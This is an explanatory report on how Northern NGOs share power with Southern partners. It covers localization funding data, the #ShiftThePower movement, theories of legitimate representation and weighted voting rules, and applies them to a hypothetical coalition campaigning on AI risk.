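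Southern groups sometimes completely reject what international organisations want. Hall and colleagues report that organised working children in Bolivia persuaded politicians to lower the effective minimum working age, against international treaty standards. Many Northern children's charities would consider this a mistake, and Bolivia later raised the age again. A Northern NGO that promises to follow Southern partners should expect to disagree with some of them and decide in advance how to respond. Hall and colleagues think researchers still cannot explain why groups with little money or status succeed only in some cases.

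Southern advocates still make Jubilee South's complaint. Efange, Ouldali and Woodroffe interviewed advocates from around the world for *What is the role of Northern organisations in global justice advocacy?* (2022), written for a British network of NGOs working on gender. Emilia Reyes, of the Mexican organisation Equidad de Género, said that Northern groups were "toning down the message" and slowing others down. Stefano Prato, of the Society for International Development, suggested starting with a shared analysis of the problem because, he said, people agree on that more easily than on solutions. Similarly, in Dakar both sides agreed that some debts were illegitimate but not that countries should refuse to pay them.

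*Reimagining civil society collaborations in development* (Van Wessel, Kontinen and Bawole, 2022) proposes a larger change, in which Northern organisations follow the agendas and ways of working that Southern ones already have. For a campaign, this would mean letting groups in each country work out what they want before anyone drafts an international demand. That is slower, and Northern organisers have to accept the risk that the groups will decide their most urgent problem is a national law and that they do not need an international campaign.

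## Localization and "shift the power": what they demand and what has changed

Aid organisations have been promising for about ten years to let Southern groups take the lead, but their record on funding is poor. Southern partners seem to have gained more influence over the design of individual projects, though most of the evidence comes from NGOs' own accounts.

### Four names for the reform

*Where do we go from here?* (Banks, Bukenya and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes four terms by their origins and aims. The table adds the role each seems to leave to Northern NGOs.

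| Term | Origin | Main demand | Role left to Northern NGOs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Localization | Humanitarian aid | Move money and responsibility to organisations in the countries where the work is done | Often still an intermediary |
| Locally led development | Development agencies and NGOs | Give people who receive aid more control over what it is for | Supporter |
| Shift the power | Community philanthropy, from 2016 | Let communities and local organisations control development themselves | A smaller one, on local groups' terms |
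| Decolonisation | Struggles against colonial rule | End discrimination and unequal structures, in aid and beyond it | None guaranteed |

Suppose a Dutch charity pays a Ugandan NGO to run clinics. The charity could localize its work by passing on more money while still choosing where the clinics go. Locally led development would leave that choice to Ugandans. Supporters of "shift the power" would ask whether the villages could organize their own health service, with the charity helping only where they want it to. Someone who wants to decolonize aid might ask why the charity's Dutch doctors count as experts and the Ugandan nurses as people who need training.

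Nearly half of the Northern NGOs that Banks and colleagues surveyed used the terms interchangeably, as did over 30% of the Southern ones. Northern NGOs that preferred one term mostly chose localization, which is the most ambiguous. According to *What does "local" mean in localisation, and why it matters* (Wells, Maung and Scott, 2026), some people use it to mean small changes in funding and others a radical change in power, so almost everyone in humanitarian aid can say they support it.

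### The Grand Bargain and its 25% target

In 2015, 29 international NGOs signed the Charter4Change agreement and promised to send more money directly to Southern organisations, according to Devex's *Dispute over Grand Bargain localization commitments boils over*. The largest donors and aid agencies made a broader agreement, the Grand Bargain, at the World Humanitarian Summit in 2016. They promised to give at least 25% of their humanitarian funding to local and national organisations "as directly as possible" by 2020.

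Direct funding goes straight from the donor to the local organisation. "As directly as possible" allows one intermediary, as Development Initiatives explains. In the hypothetical Canadian grant for drought relief, the C$600,000 that reached the Kenyan NGO through the Ottawa NGO would count towards the 25% target but would not be direct. If the ministry had paid a UN agency, which then paid the Ottawa NGO, the same C$600,000 would not have counted.

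*The state of international humanitarian funding to local and national actors* (Pearson and Rieger, 2026), a study for the think tank ODI Global, has the best current figures. Local and national organisations received 9.5% of international humanitarian funding in 2024, about $3.6 billion, down from 10.8% in 2023. Direct funding was only 3.8% in 2024, and the preliminary figure for 2025 is 4.4%. Between 2022 and 2024, local organisations received less than 25% of humanitarian funding in every country with a UN humanitarian response plan.

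Even these percentages overstate what local NGOs receive, because the target also covers governments and Red Cross and Red Crescent societies in the affected countries. Local NGOs received about half of the money, or roughly 5% of all humanitarian funding. Saudi Arabia supplied over 60% of the direct funding in 2025, mostly to the governments of Yemen and Syria. One large payment to a ministry could therefore raise the direct share without any donor changing how it treats NGOs.

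The figures could also be too low, because many intermediaries do not publish what they pass on. A group of international NGOs reported giving local organisations $717 million in 2024, but Pearson and Rieger could find only $14 million of it in one public database and $24 million in another. The World Food Programme's figure is almost seven times what its public data show, probably in part because it counts food and cash that local groups hand out but cannot spend themselves. Even with the higher figures from these NGOs and the UN agencies, a rough calculation puts the share at about 16%.

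According to a summary of their reports on ReliefWeb, most donor governments say they cannot fund local organisations directly, although four said they had reached 25% through one intermediary. One reason is that a ministry with few staff finds it easier to manage one grant of $50 million than five hundred grants of $100,000. Donors often instead use the UN's country-based pooled funds, which combine money from several governments and distribute it within one country. These funds have a much better record than the rest of the system, and gave 46% of their money to local and national organisations in 2025.

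### #ShiftThePower and the letter about "local" offices

While the Grand Bargain asks donors to move their money, the #ShiftThePower movement, which began in Johannesburg in December 2016, started from the resources that communities already have. The Global Fund for Community Foundations (GFCF) chose the hashtag for a summit there on community philanthropy, in which local people pool money and decide how to use it. In *The birth of #ShiftThePower* (Hodgson, 2021), the GFCF's director recalls that about 400 people from 70 countries came, most of them from the Global South. She thought that people who depended on funders had few incentives to criticise them, and she wanted the summit to make criticism easier.

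Anyone can use the #ShiftThePower hashtag, and Hodgson was pleased that organisations of every size did, including the Dutch foreign ministry. But a ministry can use the slogan without giving anything up, and the movement has no equivalent of the 25% target to check the ministry against. A second summit, in Bogotá in 2023, drew 730 participants from 77 countries, according to GFCF's *Community philanthropy and #ShiftThePower*. Interest has clearly grown, but attendance is weak evidence of who makes decisions.

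The movement made a more specific demand in openDemocracy's *An open letter to International NGOs* (2020): "We need to be supported, not competed with". The letter came out of an angry discussion in the movement's WhatsApp group, after international NGOs had been asking members for advice on raising money in their countries. It describes a common strategy in which an international NGO turns its country office into a "local" organisation with a local board, then asks people in that country for donations. The signatories, mostly Southern organisations, argued that this took money away from local groups and kept them dependent on grants from the same international NGOs.

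The complaint partly assumes that the amount people will give is fixed. A large charity's advertising might reach people who have never donated, and some of them might later give to smaller groups. But if the main obstacle is the cost of asking people, as the donation experiment in Mexico City and Bogotá suggests, an organisation with its own marketing department has the advantage. The letter proposes that international NGOs reduce their own presence and use their fundraising skills to help local groups raise money for themselves, which would address this problem directly.

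It is harder to say what a country office should do if it wants to become independent. Under the IASC's definition, it can count as local once it governs itself and raises its own money, but the signatories objected to such offices raising money locally. In Banks and colleagues' survey, six Northern NGOs mentioned nationalising country offices or moving headquarters south as ways to reduce inequality. Local groups that have to compete with the new offices may disagree that these changes reduce it.

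### New pledges, then the cuts

Donors and NGOs kept making pledges after missing the 2020 deadline. The Grand Bargain's members renewed it in 2021 and again in 2023. Also in 2021, the US aid agency, USAID, promised to give a quarter of its funding to local partners by 2025, but the share they received stayed at about a tenth over the next two years. In 2022 several large international NGOs, including Oxfam and CARE, signed the Pledge for Change, which commits them to more equal partnerships and more respectful portrayals of the people they help.

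They also gave Southern organisations a place in the agreement's leadership. NEAR, a network of Southern NGOs, became the first signatory from the Global South to join its steering group, and co-chaired an annual meeting (NEAR, *The Grand Bargain Annual Meeting*). NEAR reported that it had significant opportunities to influence the agreement's direction. Yet NEAR's *Under pressure* (October 2025) called a model steered mainly by international organisations ineffective and "no longer legitimate". NEAR could help set priorities from its seat on the steering group, but it could not make a donor government change its budget.

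By then the United States had closed USAID, and other donors were cutting aid too. Total humanitarian funding fell by 27% in 2025, according to the UN data that Pearson and Rieger use, which cover more donors than the OECD's figures. The share going directly to local organisations stayed about the same, so the amount fell by about a quarter. A percentage target does not protect local groups when total funding shrinks. Direct US funding to them dropped from around $50 million a year to $5.4 million. Direct British funding doubled to $42 million, but half went to two organisations, in Yemen and Syria.

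*What to know from the AP's report* (Gelineau 2026) notes that more than 280,000 aid workers lost their jobs after the US cuts, most of them outside the United States. In the EU SEE survey, 34% of organisations reported cuts severe enough to threaten their survival. Nearly six in ten had eliminated jobs or left vacancies unfilled, and over half had reduced, suspended or closed programmes. Almost half were less able to do advocacy, which matters to campaigns that hope to recruit them. More than half reported a significant loss of trust in their relations with donors.

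The survey reported in Poelen's *New global survey* (2026) went to nearly 1,000 organisations in August and September 2026, and 65% of the respondents were in Africa. About four-fifths of the organisations contacted did not answer. Organisations in trouble may have been keener to respond, but those that had already closed could not. A larger UN Women survey of 855 women-led and women's rights organisations in 52 crisis-affected countries had similar results, according to Down To Earth's *Aid cuts leave one million women and girls without crisis support* (2026). Two in five expected to close temporarily or permanently within a year, and 84% had seen demand for their services rise.

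The pooled funds looked like the best remaining hope for localization. The United States promised them $2 billion, and the UN's emergency relief chief wanted 70% of their money to reach local organisations. In May 2026 Pearson and Rieger doubted that the funds could grow so quickly and localize at the same time. Two months later, *Cash-strapped UN agencies receive lion's share of humanitarian pooled funds* (Usher, 2026) reported that UN agencies' share had risen steeply and direct funding to local NGOs had fallen sharply. The UN has promised to increase the local share in the next round. The agencies' larger share is not surprising, since they had lost a great deal of funding and could spend a large grant quickly, but it suggests that localization is one of the first things to suffer when large organisations are short of money.

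### What NGOs say they have changed

Partnerships can become more equal even if funding does not. Banks and colleagues surveyed NGOs online in November and December 2022 to find out what they were doing about unequal power. More than 830 people started the survey, and the analysis covers 458 of them, 247 from Northern NGOs and 211 from Southern ones. Only 267 reached the final section. The researchers used a convenience sample of whoever replied, so the results cannot be generalised to all NGOs.

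The researchers asked about five areas:

- policy, the general rules for how partners work together
- programming, the design of particular projects
- internal governance, such as boards and hiring
- funding
- language and stereotypes

Respondents described their actions in their own words, and the researchers sorted the answers into categories. On policy, 27% of Northern NGOs reported consulting their partners, 15% reported moving towards equal decision-making, and 4% said partners took the lead. They reported more change in programming, where 44% said they designed programmes with partners and about 12% said partners led.

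These percentages come from small groups. The policy figures cover only 75 Northern NGOs and the programming figures 80, so 4% is three organisations and 44% is about 35. The shares would be lower among all 247 Northern respondents, but an NGO might consult its partners and not mention it. Southern respondents reported partner-led programming less often than Northern ones did (4% against 12%), but the Southern figure is about two organisations out of 49, too few to show a real disagreement between the two sides.

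The difference between policy and programming is more informative because policy usually comes first. A Ugandan NGO may help design every part of a girls' education project after its Dutch partner has decided to fund only education, for three years, and to require quarterly reports. On the participation ladders, the NGO has reached partnership on the project but at best consultation on the rules that govern it.

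On funding, the most common action was help with fundraising, which 38% of Northern and 35% of Southern NGOs mentioned. This usually meant training partners to find other donors. One Northern respondent hoped it would make partners less dependent but said, "In practice this remains very difficult". Nearly 30% of Northern NGOs mentioned giving more flexible funding or core funding, which pays for an organisation's general costs. Around a fifth of respondents in each group had also changed their language, avoiding words such as "beneficiaries" and "field office".

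### Fourteen actions, three theories of power

To judge whether such actions make NGOs more equal, Banks and colleagues took the 14 that at least 10% of organisations had reported and assessed each against three theories:

- **Dahl:** does the action shift decision-making power?
- **Pfeffer and Salancik:** does it reduce outside control over the Southern NGO?
- **Scott:** does it lead to lasting change in institutions? The sociologist W. Richard Scott held that change lasts when formal rules, shared expectations and people's basic assumptions support it.

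None of the 14 passed all three tests. Partner-led programming did best on the first test because it lets Southern NGOs lead on real decisions, though Banks and colleagues thought it would last only if the partner had enough financial independence. Joint decision-making on policy shifted some authority, depending on whether the partner could enforce it. Hiring more diverse staff, adopting diversity policies, training partners in fundraising and avoiding certain phrases did not shift decision-making power.

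Nine of the 14 actions, including joint decision-making on policy, got a plain "No" on outside control. The other five had partial or indirect effects. Flexible funding, for example, removes some restrictions on how an NGO spends a grant, but the NGO still depends on the funder. On the third test, all 14 could become part of an organisation's rules, but each needed something more to last, such as enforceable commitments.

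This assessment rates types of action by their expected effects. The researchers did not follow particular partnerships to see whether the Southern NGO gained anything. A diversity policy that brings in a determined finance director might do more for partners than a joint committee that never meets. The 10% threshold also excluded rarer actions, which may be the boldest, such as Southern-led funding bids, a more equal division of budgets and partner-led policy. The assessment is therefore good evidence that the popular reforms are weak, but it does not show that every available reform is weak.

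Banks and colleagues conclude that NGOs are making incremental improvements without changing who makes the decisions and controls the money. They want a system that starts with what communities already have and uses outside money to add to it, which is close to the original idea of #ShiftThePower. This might work well for a village school or a savings group, but it is harder to imagine it working for a city under siege, or for an international campaign that no single community has much reason to fund.

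### Do local organisations cost less, know more and stay longer?

The best-known evidence on cost is a 2022 report by the Share Trust, a nonprofit that promotes local funding. *Passing the Buck* estimated that local intermediaries could deliver aid programmes 32% more cheaply than international ones. About $54 billion of aid went through UN agencies and international NGOs in 2018. At that rate, sending a quarter of this ($13.5 billion) through local intermediaries instead would save about $4.3 billion a year.

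The estimate comes from comparing salaries and overheads, and it assumes that local and international organisations would do the job equally well. Local organisations may do it as well or even better, but the study did not measure what either kind achieves. A local NGO that takes over an international one's work may also have to take over its audits and reports to donors, which would reduce the saving.

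Local NGOs cost less partly because they pay their staff less and because funders often do not cover their full overheads. Reformers want to change both. If a Kenyan accountant gets the same pay as her colleague in Ottawa and her employer gets a fair share of the overhead, the work will be fairer but the saving will be smaller, so supporters of localization who demand equal pay can't also use the full 32% saving as an argument for it.

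Small grants can be expensive too. Pearson and Rieger report that the UN refugee agency's typical grant was $198,000 for a local or national NGO and $564,000 for an international one. They also cite a 2019 paper on pooled funds in which larger grants had lower overhead costs per dollar. That finding supports giving local organisations larger grants as much as it supports using international ones. Cutting out an expensive international office probably saves money, but the exact figure is unreliable.

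The claim that local organisations know more is convincing for many tasks, such as peacebuilding by the Nigerian herders' NGO. But an NGO in Nairobi may not understand a fishing village 500 kilometres away, and local knowledge is useful only if someone acts on it. In the Pacific, Craney and Hudson (2020, cited by Banks and colleagues) found that donors' fixed priorities and demands for quick results disrupted locally led work when local leaders wanted something different.

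The recent cuts have been a hard test of the claim that local organisations stay longer. *Navigating Financing Transitions* (2026), by ICVA, a global network of humanitarian NGOs, reports that many are still helping their communities after losing international money, but that there is no detailed, structured picture of how they are coping. In the EU SEE survey, a respondent from Honduras said that staff who used to receive a monthly salary were now working for nothing. Employees of foreign charities rarely have to show such commitment. These staff stay because they live there, but their organisation may still close, so it would be wrong for donors to count on their commitment.

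### Risk without authority

Localization can make a Southern NGO responsible for the work without letting it decide how to do it. Khoury and Scott (2024, cited in Banks et al.) report that Northern NGOs in Syria subcontracted projects to Southern ones but kept control of funding, coordination and strategy. International agencies sometimes localize because their own staff cannot reach an area. Local staff go instead and take on the danger, and the share of funding going to local organisations rises.

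Financial risk also moves down the chain. Pearson and Rieger report that grants to refugee-led organisations had a median length of 24 months when the money came directly from a government or foundation, 12 months through an intermediary such as a UN agency, and 7 months through an international NGO. An organisation with seven months of funding has to start looking for its next grant almost as soon as it has hired people. The data are incomplete and include some groups in the North, so these numbers are only indicative.

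An agency could avoid much of this by giving its partner the same security budget, contract length and overhead rate it has itself, and a say in whether the work is too dangerous to do. An agency unwilling to do this is buying a cheaper service and should not call this a transfer of power.

### Which local organisations benefit

Critics also worry that money meant for communities will go to a few well-connected people in the capital. The pooled funds offer some evidence for this, since nearly all of them pay most of their local funding to a small number of organisations. But this does not prove that an elite has captured the money, because it may be that only ten NGOs in a country can pass a UN audit, or that the others work in places the fund does not cover. Showing capture would require knowing who runs the successful NGOs, how they got the grants and whether people in need received less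 as a result.

The risk of elite capture is real, especially since the 25% target includes governments. A donor could meet it by funding an authoritarian ministry and giving nothing to the groups that criticise it. However, intermediaries with headquarters in Geneva or London are also run by well-educated, well-connected people, and villagers have even less chance of removing them. Elite capture is a good reason to find out who benefits from a grant and publish the answer. It would justify keeping the money in Northern hands only if Northern organisations were more accountable than local ones to the people they serve.

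### Northern NGOs in charge of the reform

In the survey by Banks and colleagues, nearly 70% of Northern NGOs said they had started the discussion about power with their partners, compared with only a third of Southern NGOs. Of the 47 Southern NGOs that answered a later question, about five (11%) named the Northern takeover of the agenda as their main obstacle. The sample is small, but the open letter of 2020 makes a similar complaint.

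Northern NGOs may need to raise the subject of shifting power themselves, because they hold that power and a partner that fears for its grant may never bring it up. But if they also choose the remedies, they can choose ones that require them to give up little. About 9% of Northern respondents admitted fearing what success would mean for their own organisation's role and survival. Nearly a third said that big changes were beyond their control, an obstacle that only 2% of Southern respondents mentioned. Although Northern NGOs depend on their own donors, no donor prevents them from letting a partner help write their partnership policy.

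Some Northern NGOs seem willing to go further than they have so far. In the same survey, 30% of Northern respondents prioritised better and more direct access to funding for Southern NGOs, not far below the Southern share, although this would leave Northern intermediaries with less to do. Southern NGOs have less time to develop alternatives, since 36% of those asked about obstacles named the time and money it takes to work on power relations alongside their ordinary projects. Donors could pay for Southern organisations to meet and develop their own proposals, as Banks and colleagues recommend, and Northern NGOs could stay out of these meetings until the proposals are ready.

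## Who can speak for people in the Global South

A Northern coalition that wants to share decision-making still has to choose someone to share it with. Suppose an AI risk coalition wants someone on its steering committee who can speak for Kenyans, and three people apply. The first grew up in Kisumu and now works for a think tank in Geneva. The second is a Ugandan lawyer. A group of Kenyan consumer associations elected him for five years and cannot remove him sooner. The third is a British doctor who founded a patients' charity in Mombasa. No Kenyan chose her, but an assembly of patients questions her every month and can dismiss her.

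The researcher has the right origin, because she comes from the place concerned. The lawyer has authorisation, because people there chose him to speak for them. The doctor is accountable, because people there can demand an explanation from her and remove her if they dislike it. Campaigns often assume that someone with the right origin is also authorised and accountable. In *Democracy within, justice without* (2021), the philosopher Wendy Salkin points out that even authorisation and accountability, which usually go together, are separable, so someone can have one without the other. Both are matters of degree. A trade union can vote out its leader by a fixed procedure, while a loose protest movement can only disown a spokesperson, and journalists may keep interviewing that person anyway.

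A representative's origin is easy to check and often gives them useful knowledge. Laura Montanaro notes in *Who Elected Oxfam?* that living near people, or sharing their race or gender, may also make it easier to talk with them and answer to them. However, she has argued elsewhere that communities may care more about whether a representative keeps in touch and gets results. Representatives are much less often authorised by the people they speak for. Fowler writes in *NGDOs as international advocates* that most development NGOs have no governing members, only directors or trustees who choose their own successors.

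### Three answers to "Who elected Oxfam?"

In 2000, after protests at meetings of the World Trade Organization and the World Bank, *The Economist* asked who can speak for people in the Global South. Oxfam was not elected, but researchers disagree about how much that matters.

Lisa Jordan and Peter van Tuijl, who had worked in advocacy networks, argue in *Political Responsibility in NGO Advocacy* (1998) that campaigning NGOs represent people. Many NGOs deny this because they think local communities can speak for themselves. Jordan and van Tuijl reply that communities cannot do so everywhere that matters, since a decision about one village may start in Washington, follow standards from Brussels and use money from Tokyo. An NGO that takes the villagers' case to Washington therefore has a "political responsibility" to them. How well it meets that responsibility can be judged on practical matters,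 such as who sets the agenda, who bears the risks, who controls the money and whether anyone translates the documents.

Jordan and van Tuijl's best example is the campaign against the Sardar Sarovar dam on India's Narmada river, which threatened to flood the land of over 250,000 tribal people. The villagers first wanted proper compensation. They turned against the dam when it became clear that the authorities could not provide this, and the foreign campaigners gradually followed them. The villagers had not elected the campaigners in Washington, but the movement in the valley could stop sending information to activists who went too far. Hardly any money crossed borders, so foreign NGOs could not use grants to control the movement. The worst example is a campaign over oil drilling on the land of Ecuador's Huaorani people, in which American and European groups mostly took positions without consulting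 the Huaorani. One group tried to make a deal that would have let the oil company build a road through Huaorani territory. Jordan and van Tuijl accept that Narmada was exceptional, and suggest that most campaigns should aim for compatible goals and regular contact.

Montanaro defends "self-appointed representatives", unelected people or groups who claim to speak for others and whom decision-makers accept in that role. She distinguishes the people they claim to speak for from the people who can authorise them and hold them to account. The musician Bono claims to speak for Africans affected by poverty and disease, but he seeks authorisation from the more than seven million members of his organisation, ONE. If few of those members are the Africans he speaks for, he may still help those Africans, but not democratically. Montanaro wants to call this representation because the term makes clear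 that he has obligations to them. Otherwise an NGO might think it had obligations only to its donors and members.

Jennifer Rubenstein disagrees in *The Misuse of Power, Not Bad Representation* (2014). She thinks NGOs can easily escape the charge of bad representation by saying they never claimed to represent anyone. She cites a survey in *NGOs' transnational advocacy networks* (Hudson, 2001), in which under 10% of the NGOs claimed to speak for the South or Southern NGOs. Her main case is a 2010 US law that required companies to show that their minerals either came from outside the Democratic Republic of Congo or had not contributed to the conflict there. Two Northern NGOs, Enough and Global Witness, helped write the law. Rubenstein says they also influenced who spoke at an official hearing on the rules, though Enough denies involvement in the hearing. Critics, including Congolese activists,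 had warned that mining companies would leave and tens of thousands of miners would lose their jobs. Rubenstein thinks this largely happened, but Enough disputed it, and she accepts that later evidence might prove her wrong.

She identifies four ways in which NGOs misuse power:

- They seriously harm the basic interests of poor or marginalised people.
- They displace those people, or others with a better claim to represent them.
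- They keep the ability to interfere in people's lives without having to consider what those people want.
- They make "lowball" offers, which a partner accepts only because past or present injustice has left it with nothing better.

Displacement is the concern most relevant to AI campaigns. Even if the minerals law had worked perfectly, Rubenstein would object that the two NGOs took up space in which Congolese groups could have spoken. The NGOs could not answer this by saying they were only offering expert advice. In her view, Northern NGOs are often second-best representatives, so they should sometimes step back and support someone else.

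Rubenstein's test seems better for judging a Northern coalition, because it applies to anyone with influence, whatever they claim. But it does not show which Southern organisation should speak when the coalition steps back. Montanaro's distinction is more useful for that choice, because it draws attention to who can dismiss the representative.

### Should everyone affected have a say?

In her dissertation, *The democratic legitimacy of 'self-appointed' representatives*, Montanaro bases the case for such representatives on the idea that people whom a decision may affect should have some say in it. Political theorists call this the All-Affected Principle, and Fung and Gray (2024), in *The All-Affected Principle*, attribute much of its appeal to its simplicity. For an AI coalition, the argument has three premises:

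1. People should have a say in decisions that significantly affect them.
2. The coalition's choice of demands significantly affects people in the Global South.
3. Giving Southern organisations a decision role, in which their choice can change the outcome, gives those people a say.

If all three are true, the coalition should give Southern organisations decision roles.

The first premise is attractive because, as Warren (2017) puts it in *The All Affected Interests Principle*, people without a say are likely to be subject to forces they can hardly control. But it is hard to decide who counts as affected. Angell and Huseby (2020) ask whether every interest counts or only especially important ones, and whether a decision must actually, probably or only possibly affect someone. Nobody can know who is actually affected until the decision has been made, which is too late to include them. The philosopher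 Robert Goodin's expansive version of the principle takes in everyone whom any possible decision might affect, which could mean the whole world. *Democracy and the All-Affected Principle* argues that only this version is coherent, but that it cannot settle who belongs in a democratic decision, which was the principle's purpose. Including everyone is impractical for a town council, but less of a problem for a campaign about AI risks that could affect everyone.

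A narrower principle gives a say only to people who must obey the resulting law. A coalition's open letter binds nobody, so this principle would give no outsider a claim to help write it. However, Goodin and Arrhenius (2024) argue in *Enfranchising all subjected* that this principle has serious problems and needs supplementing with the All-Affected Principle.

The second premise depends on how influential the coalition is. Five friends in Toronto can publish a letter about AI without asking anyone in Nairobi, since they are unlikely to change any law. But Rubenstein describes influential NGOs as having "quasi-governmental power", because they help shape what governments force people to do. A coalition that drafts treaty text for ministers has much more of this power than the five friends, so the people it affects have a stronger claim to take part.

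### If AI threatens everyone, does the South have a special claim?

An uncontrolled AI system that killed everyone would be as bad for a family in Toronto as for one in Lagos. Even if this gives people in the Global South only an equal claim to representation, most Northern-led committees would have to change a lot, because most of the world's people live in the South. Southern members would need a special claim only to justify more than an equal share, such as a veto. Equal shares would also favor the South's most populous countries. If seats followed population, China and India would get about a third of them, and Fiji would probably get none.

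One argument for a special claim is that poorer countries are more vulnerable. An engineered pandemic, for example, would probably kill more people where hospitals are scarce. Angell and Huseby argue in *The All Affected Principle, and the weighting of votes* that a person's vote on each decision should count in proportion to how much that decision affects her. Southern members might then get more weight in votes on surveillance exports, if their countries have weak privacy laws, but not in votes on AI systems that could cause human extinction. But vulnerability does not follow the line between North and South very closely. A wealthy family in São Paulo may be safer from a pandemic than a poor one in rural Mississippi. Vulnerability is therefore a better argument for including particular groups at risk than for giving the whole South extra votes.

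A second argument is that Southerners have less say elsewhere. Fung and Gray describe people who are profoundly affected by a decision but have no democratic way to influence it because it is made in another state. A Kenyan, unlike a Californian, cannot vote for politicians who regulate the leading American AI companies. A seat in the coalition would partly make up for this. Montanaro likewise thinks self-appointed representatives are good for democracy when they speak for people with little political influence, but may harm it when they speak for people whom existing institutions already serve well. This seems the strongest argument for Southerners having a special claim, although it also applies to people in small Northern countries without major AI companies. Southern governments' votes at the United Nations give a Kenyan little control over an American company, and even less if her own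 government ignores her.

A third argument is that people who would be harmed by a prohibition have a good claim to help design it. The minerals law threatened the jobs of the Congolese miners, but not the Northern NGOs that supported it. The harm from AI red lines would vary with the rule. A ban on self-copying AI would hardly affect a Kenyan clinic. A broad halt to more capable AI might delay medical software that would help most in places with few doctors, and a strict licensing system might be too expensive for small developers in Dhaka. American shareholders could make the same claim because they might lose profits, but losing a livelihood is usually worse than receiving a smaller dividend, and Rubenstein's first test gives more weight to the basic interests of poor people.

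These arguments support different shares of decision-making power on different questions, so they do not establish a general right for the South to decide. They also concern people rather than organisations, and the third premise assumes that giving a Southern organisation a seat gives those people a say.

### Four hard cases

An NGO in the capital that depends on foreign grants comes from the right country, but the people it speaks for may not have authorised it and may be unable to hold it to account. Jordan and van Tuijl describe how Nepal's national NGOs campaigned against the Arun III dam, which was to be built in a remote valley with World Bank money. The NGOs had weak connections to people in the valley. When the Bank withdrew in 1995, they were at first afraid to celebrate openly, because some local groups had expected to benefit from the dam. Foreign NGOs, meanwhile, issued a statement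 presuming that people in Nepal were dancing in the street. A capital-city NGO can still explain its country's laws and politics better than most foreigners can. A London NGO has no mandate either, so a capital-city NGO's lack of one is a poor reason to leave the decision to the London NGO.

A Southern government and its civil society may also disagree. In 2011 Oxfam and three Ghanaian NGOs published a report calling for free health care in place of Ghana's national insurance scheme. The insurance authority had implied that the scheme covered 62% of the population, but the report said the figure could be as low as 18%. The authority accused Oxfam of trying to "tarnish a home grown African initiative", though it later changed its method and produced a much lower estimate. Ghanaians were on both sides, so nationality could not settle the dispute. Ghana's elected government had the better claim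 to speak for the country, but this claim did not make its figures right. The NGOs were also asking the government to keep its election promise of universal insurance, which is easier to defend than asking a foreign parliament for a new law.

An AI coalition could therefore back local groups that want to ban facial recognition even if their elected government wants to buy it, but the coalition should not say the country supports the ban. An unelected government has a much weaker claim to speak for its people. But Salkin warns that it is hard to tell whether oppressed people are silent because they agree or because they are afraid, so a coalition should not assume they support the government's critics either.

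Southern networks can also disagree with each other. In 1988 the American company Scott Paper announced a plantation and pulp mill in Irian Jaya, the Indonesian half of New Guinea. A coalition of NGOs based in Jakarta objected, and American and European groups that worked closely with it threatened a consumer boycott. But five local NGOs basically accepted the project and were negotiating over jobs, compensation and land, which the communities wanted to lease rather than sell. Scott withdrew in October 1989, partly because of the campaign. One local NGO agreed that it would be best to stop the project, but asked what the foreign groups would do if a less cooperative company took over. The foreign groups had suspected that local people were poorly informed and worn down by repression. This worry was reasonable, but they could have checked it by communicating better with the local NGOs.

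When two Southern networks disagree, a coalition could report both positions and give extra weight to the people who would lose most if the campaign turned out to be wrong. It should not just choose the network that agrees with it and call this listening to the South. Having two seats would also help. Salkin thinks several spokespeople can usefully challenge one another and show outsiders that a group does not have a single opinion.

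Unlike the capital-city NGO, a mass-membership union has members who can elect and dismiss its leaders, but they may never have discussed AI. Jordan and van Tuijl note that a union's mandate comes from its members and covers negotiations with their employer. A union leader who endorses a ban on self-copying AI therefore cannot assume that half a million farm workers agree with her. However, the union could ask outside experts to explain the options and then put the question to its annual congress. A union can probably find experts more easily than a small NGO can recruit a mass membership.

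### What the holder of a Southern seat can claim

The seat holder can say what her organisation thinks, what its members have voted for and what she knows about her country. She can also warn that a proposed ban would hurt people nobody has consulted. She needs good evidence for this, but not a mandate from everyone concerned. She cannot claim that "the Global South" supports the coalition's demands, because nobody has authorised her to speak for billions of people. The coalition should not claim it either just because she has a seat.

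Diplomats may treat the holder of a Southern seat as the voice of the South. Salkin argues that an audience can make someone a representative without an election, and even against that person's wishes. One of her examples is Booker T. Washington, who in an 1895 speech offered white Southerners the cooperation of Black Americans and played down demands for social equality. W. E. B. Du Bois objected that white Americans were eager to treat Washington's modest demands as everything Black people wanted. Governments may likewise assume that if the holder of a Southern seat accepts a weak limit on surveillance, Southern groups will not ask for more. The seat holder should therefore make clear whom she speaks for, and say so when others in the South disagree.

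A representative needs a mandate that states what she may decide alone and what she must take back to others. She need not consult everyone. About 40,000 Black residents of Montgomery, Alabama, rode the buses before the 1955 boycott, so the organisers consulted leaders from different parts of the community. If she has to act before she can consult anyone, she should explain her decision afterwards and invite criticism. Martin Luther King Jr. published the details of closed negotiations that the boycotters might otherwise never have heard about. In the Narmada campaign, activists translated information from abroad into tribal languages. An AI coalition could pay for similar translation, since an English report on a website would not reach many of the people concerned.

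The case for rotating the seat is less clear. Salkin rejects self-imposed term limits because a power-hungry representative will not leave voluntarily and a good one takes valuable skills with her. She would rather have representatives train their own competitors and successors. But a coalition can deal with the first problem by setting a fixed term in its rules, and reduce the second by letting the old and new holders overlap for a few months. Rotation also makes the holder less likely to spend years at international meetings and lose touch with her own country, which Jordan and van Tuijl consider a serious danger. Southern organisations should choose the successor themselves, because a Northern secretariat could use the choice to replace a critic with someone more agreeable.

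## Voting rules, vetoes and budgets that gave Southern members formal power

A Southern representative can have a clear mandate and still lose every vote. In the arms campaigns, for example, Southern groups joined steering committees that Northern organisations had founded, but a seat gives its holder little power if the other members can always outvote them. A few international organisations guarantee Southern members a fixed share of the votes, or require their separate consent.

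### Half the votes for a quarter of the members

Suppose a campaign network has 90 Northern members and 30 Southern ones. If each member has one vote, the Northern members can pass anything they agree on, even under a two-thirds rule, which requires 80 votes. Now suppose the network gives each group 50 points to divide equally among its members. A Northern vote is then worth about 0.56 points and a Southern vote about 1.67, three times as much.

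How well this protects the South depends on the majority a proposal needs. The table shows how many Southern votes a proposal needs if all 90 Northern members support it. The last row is a double majority, which requires a majority both overall and within a named group, here the South.

| Rule | Southern votes needed |
|---|---|
| One vote each, simple or two-thirds majority | 0 of 30 |
| Equal group weight, simple majority | 1 of 30 |
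| Equal group weight, two-thirds majority | 10 of 30 |
| Double majority | 16 of 30 |

Even when the North and South have equal shares of the vote, Northern members who vote together can win a simple majority by persuading just one Southern member, possibly one that receives a grant from them.

Equal weight also stops either side from gaining votes by recruiting. If another 30 Southern organisations join, the South still has 50 points, and each Southern vote loses half its value. This gives existing Southern members a reason to keep newcomers out, which could be a problem if those existing members are mostly large NGOs from capital cities.

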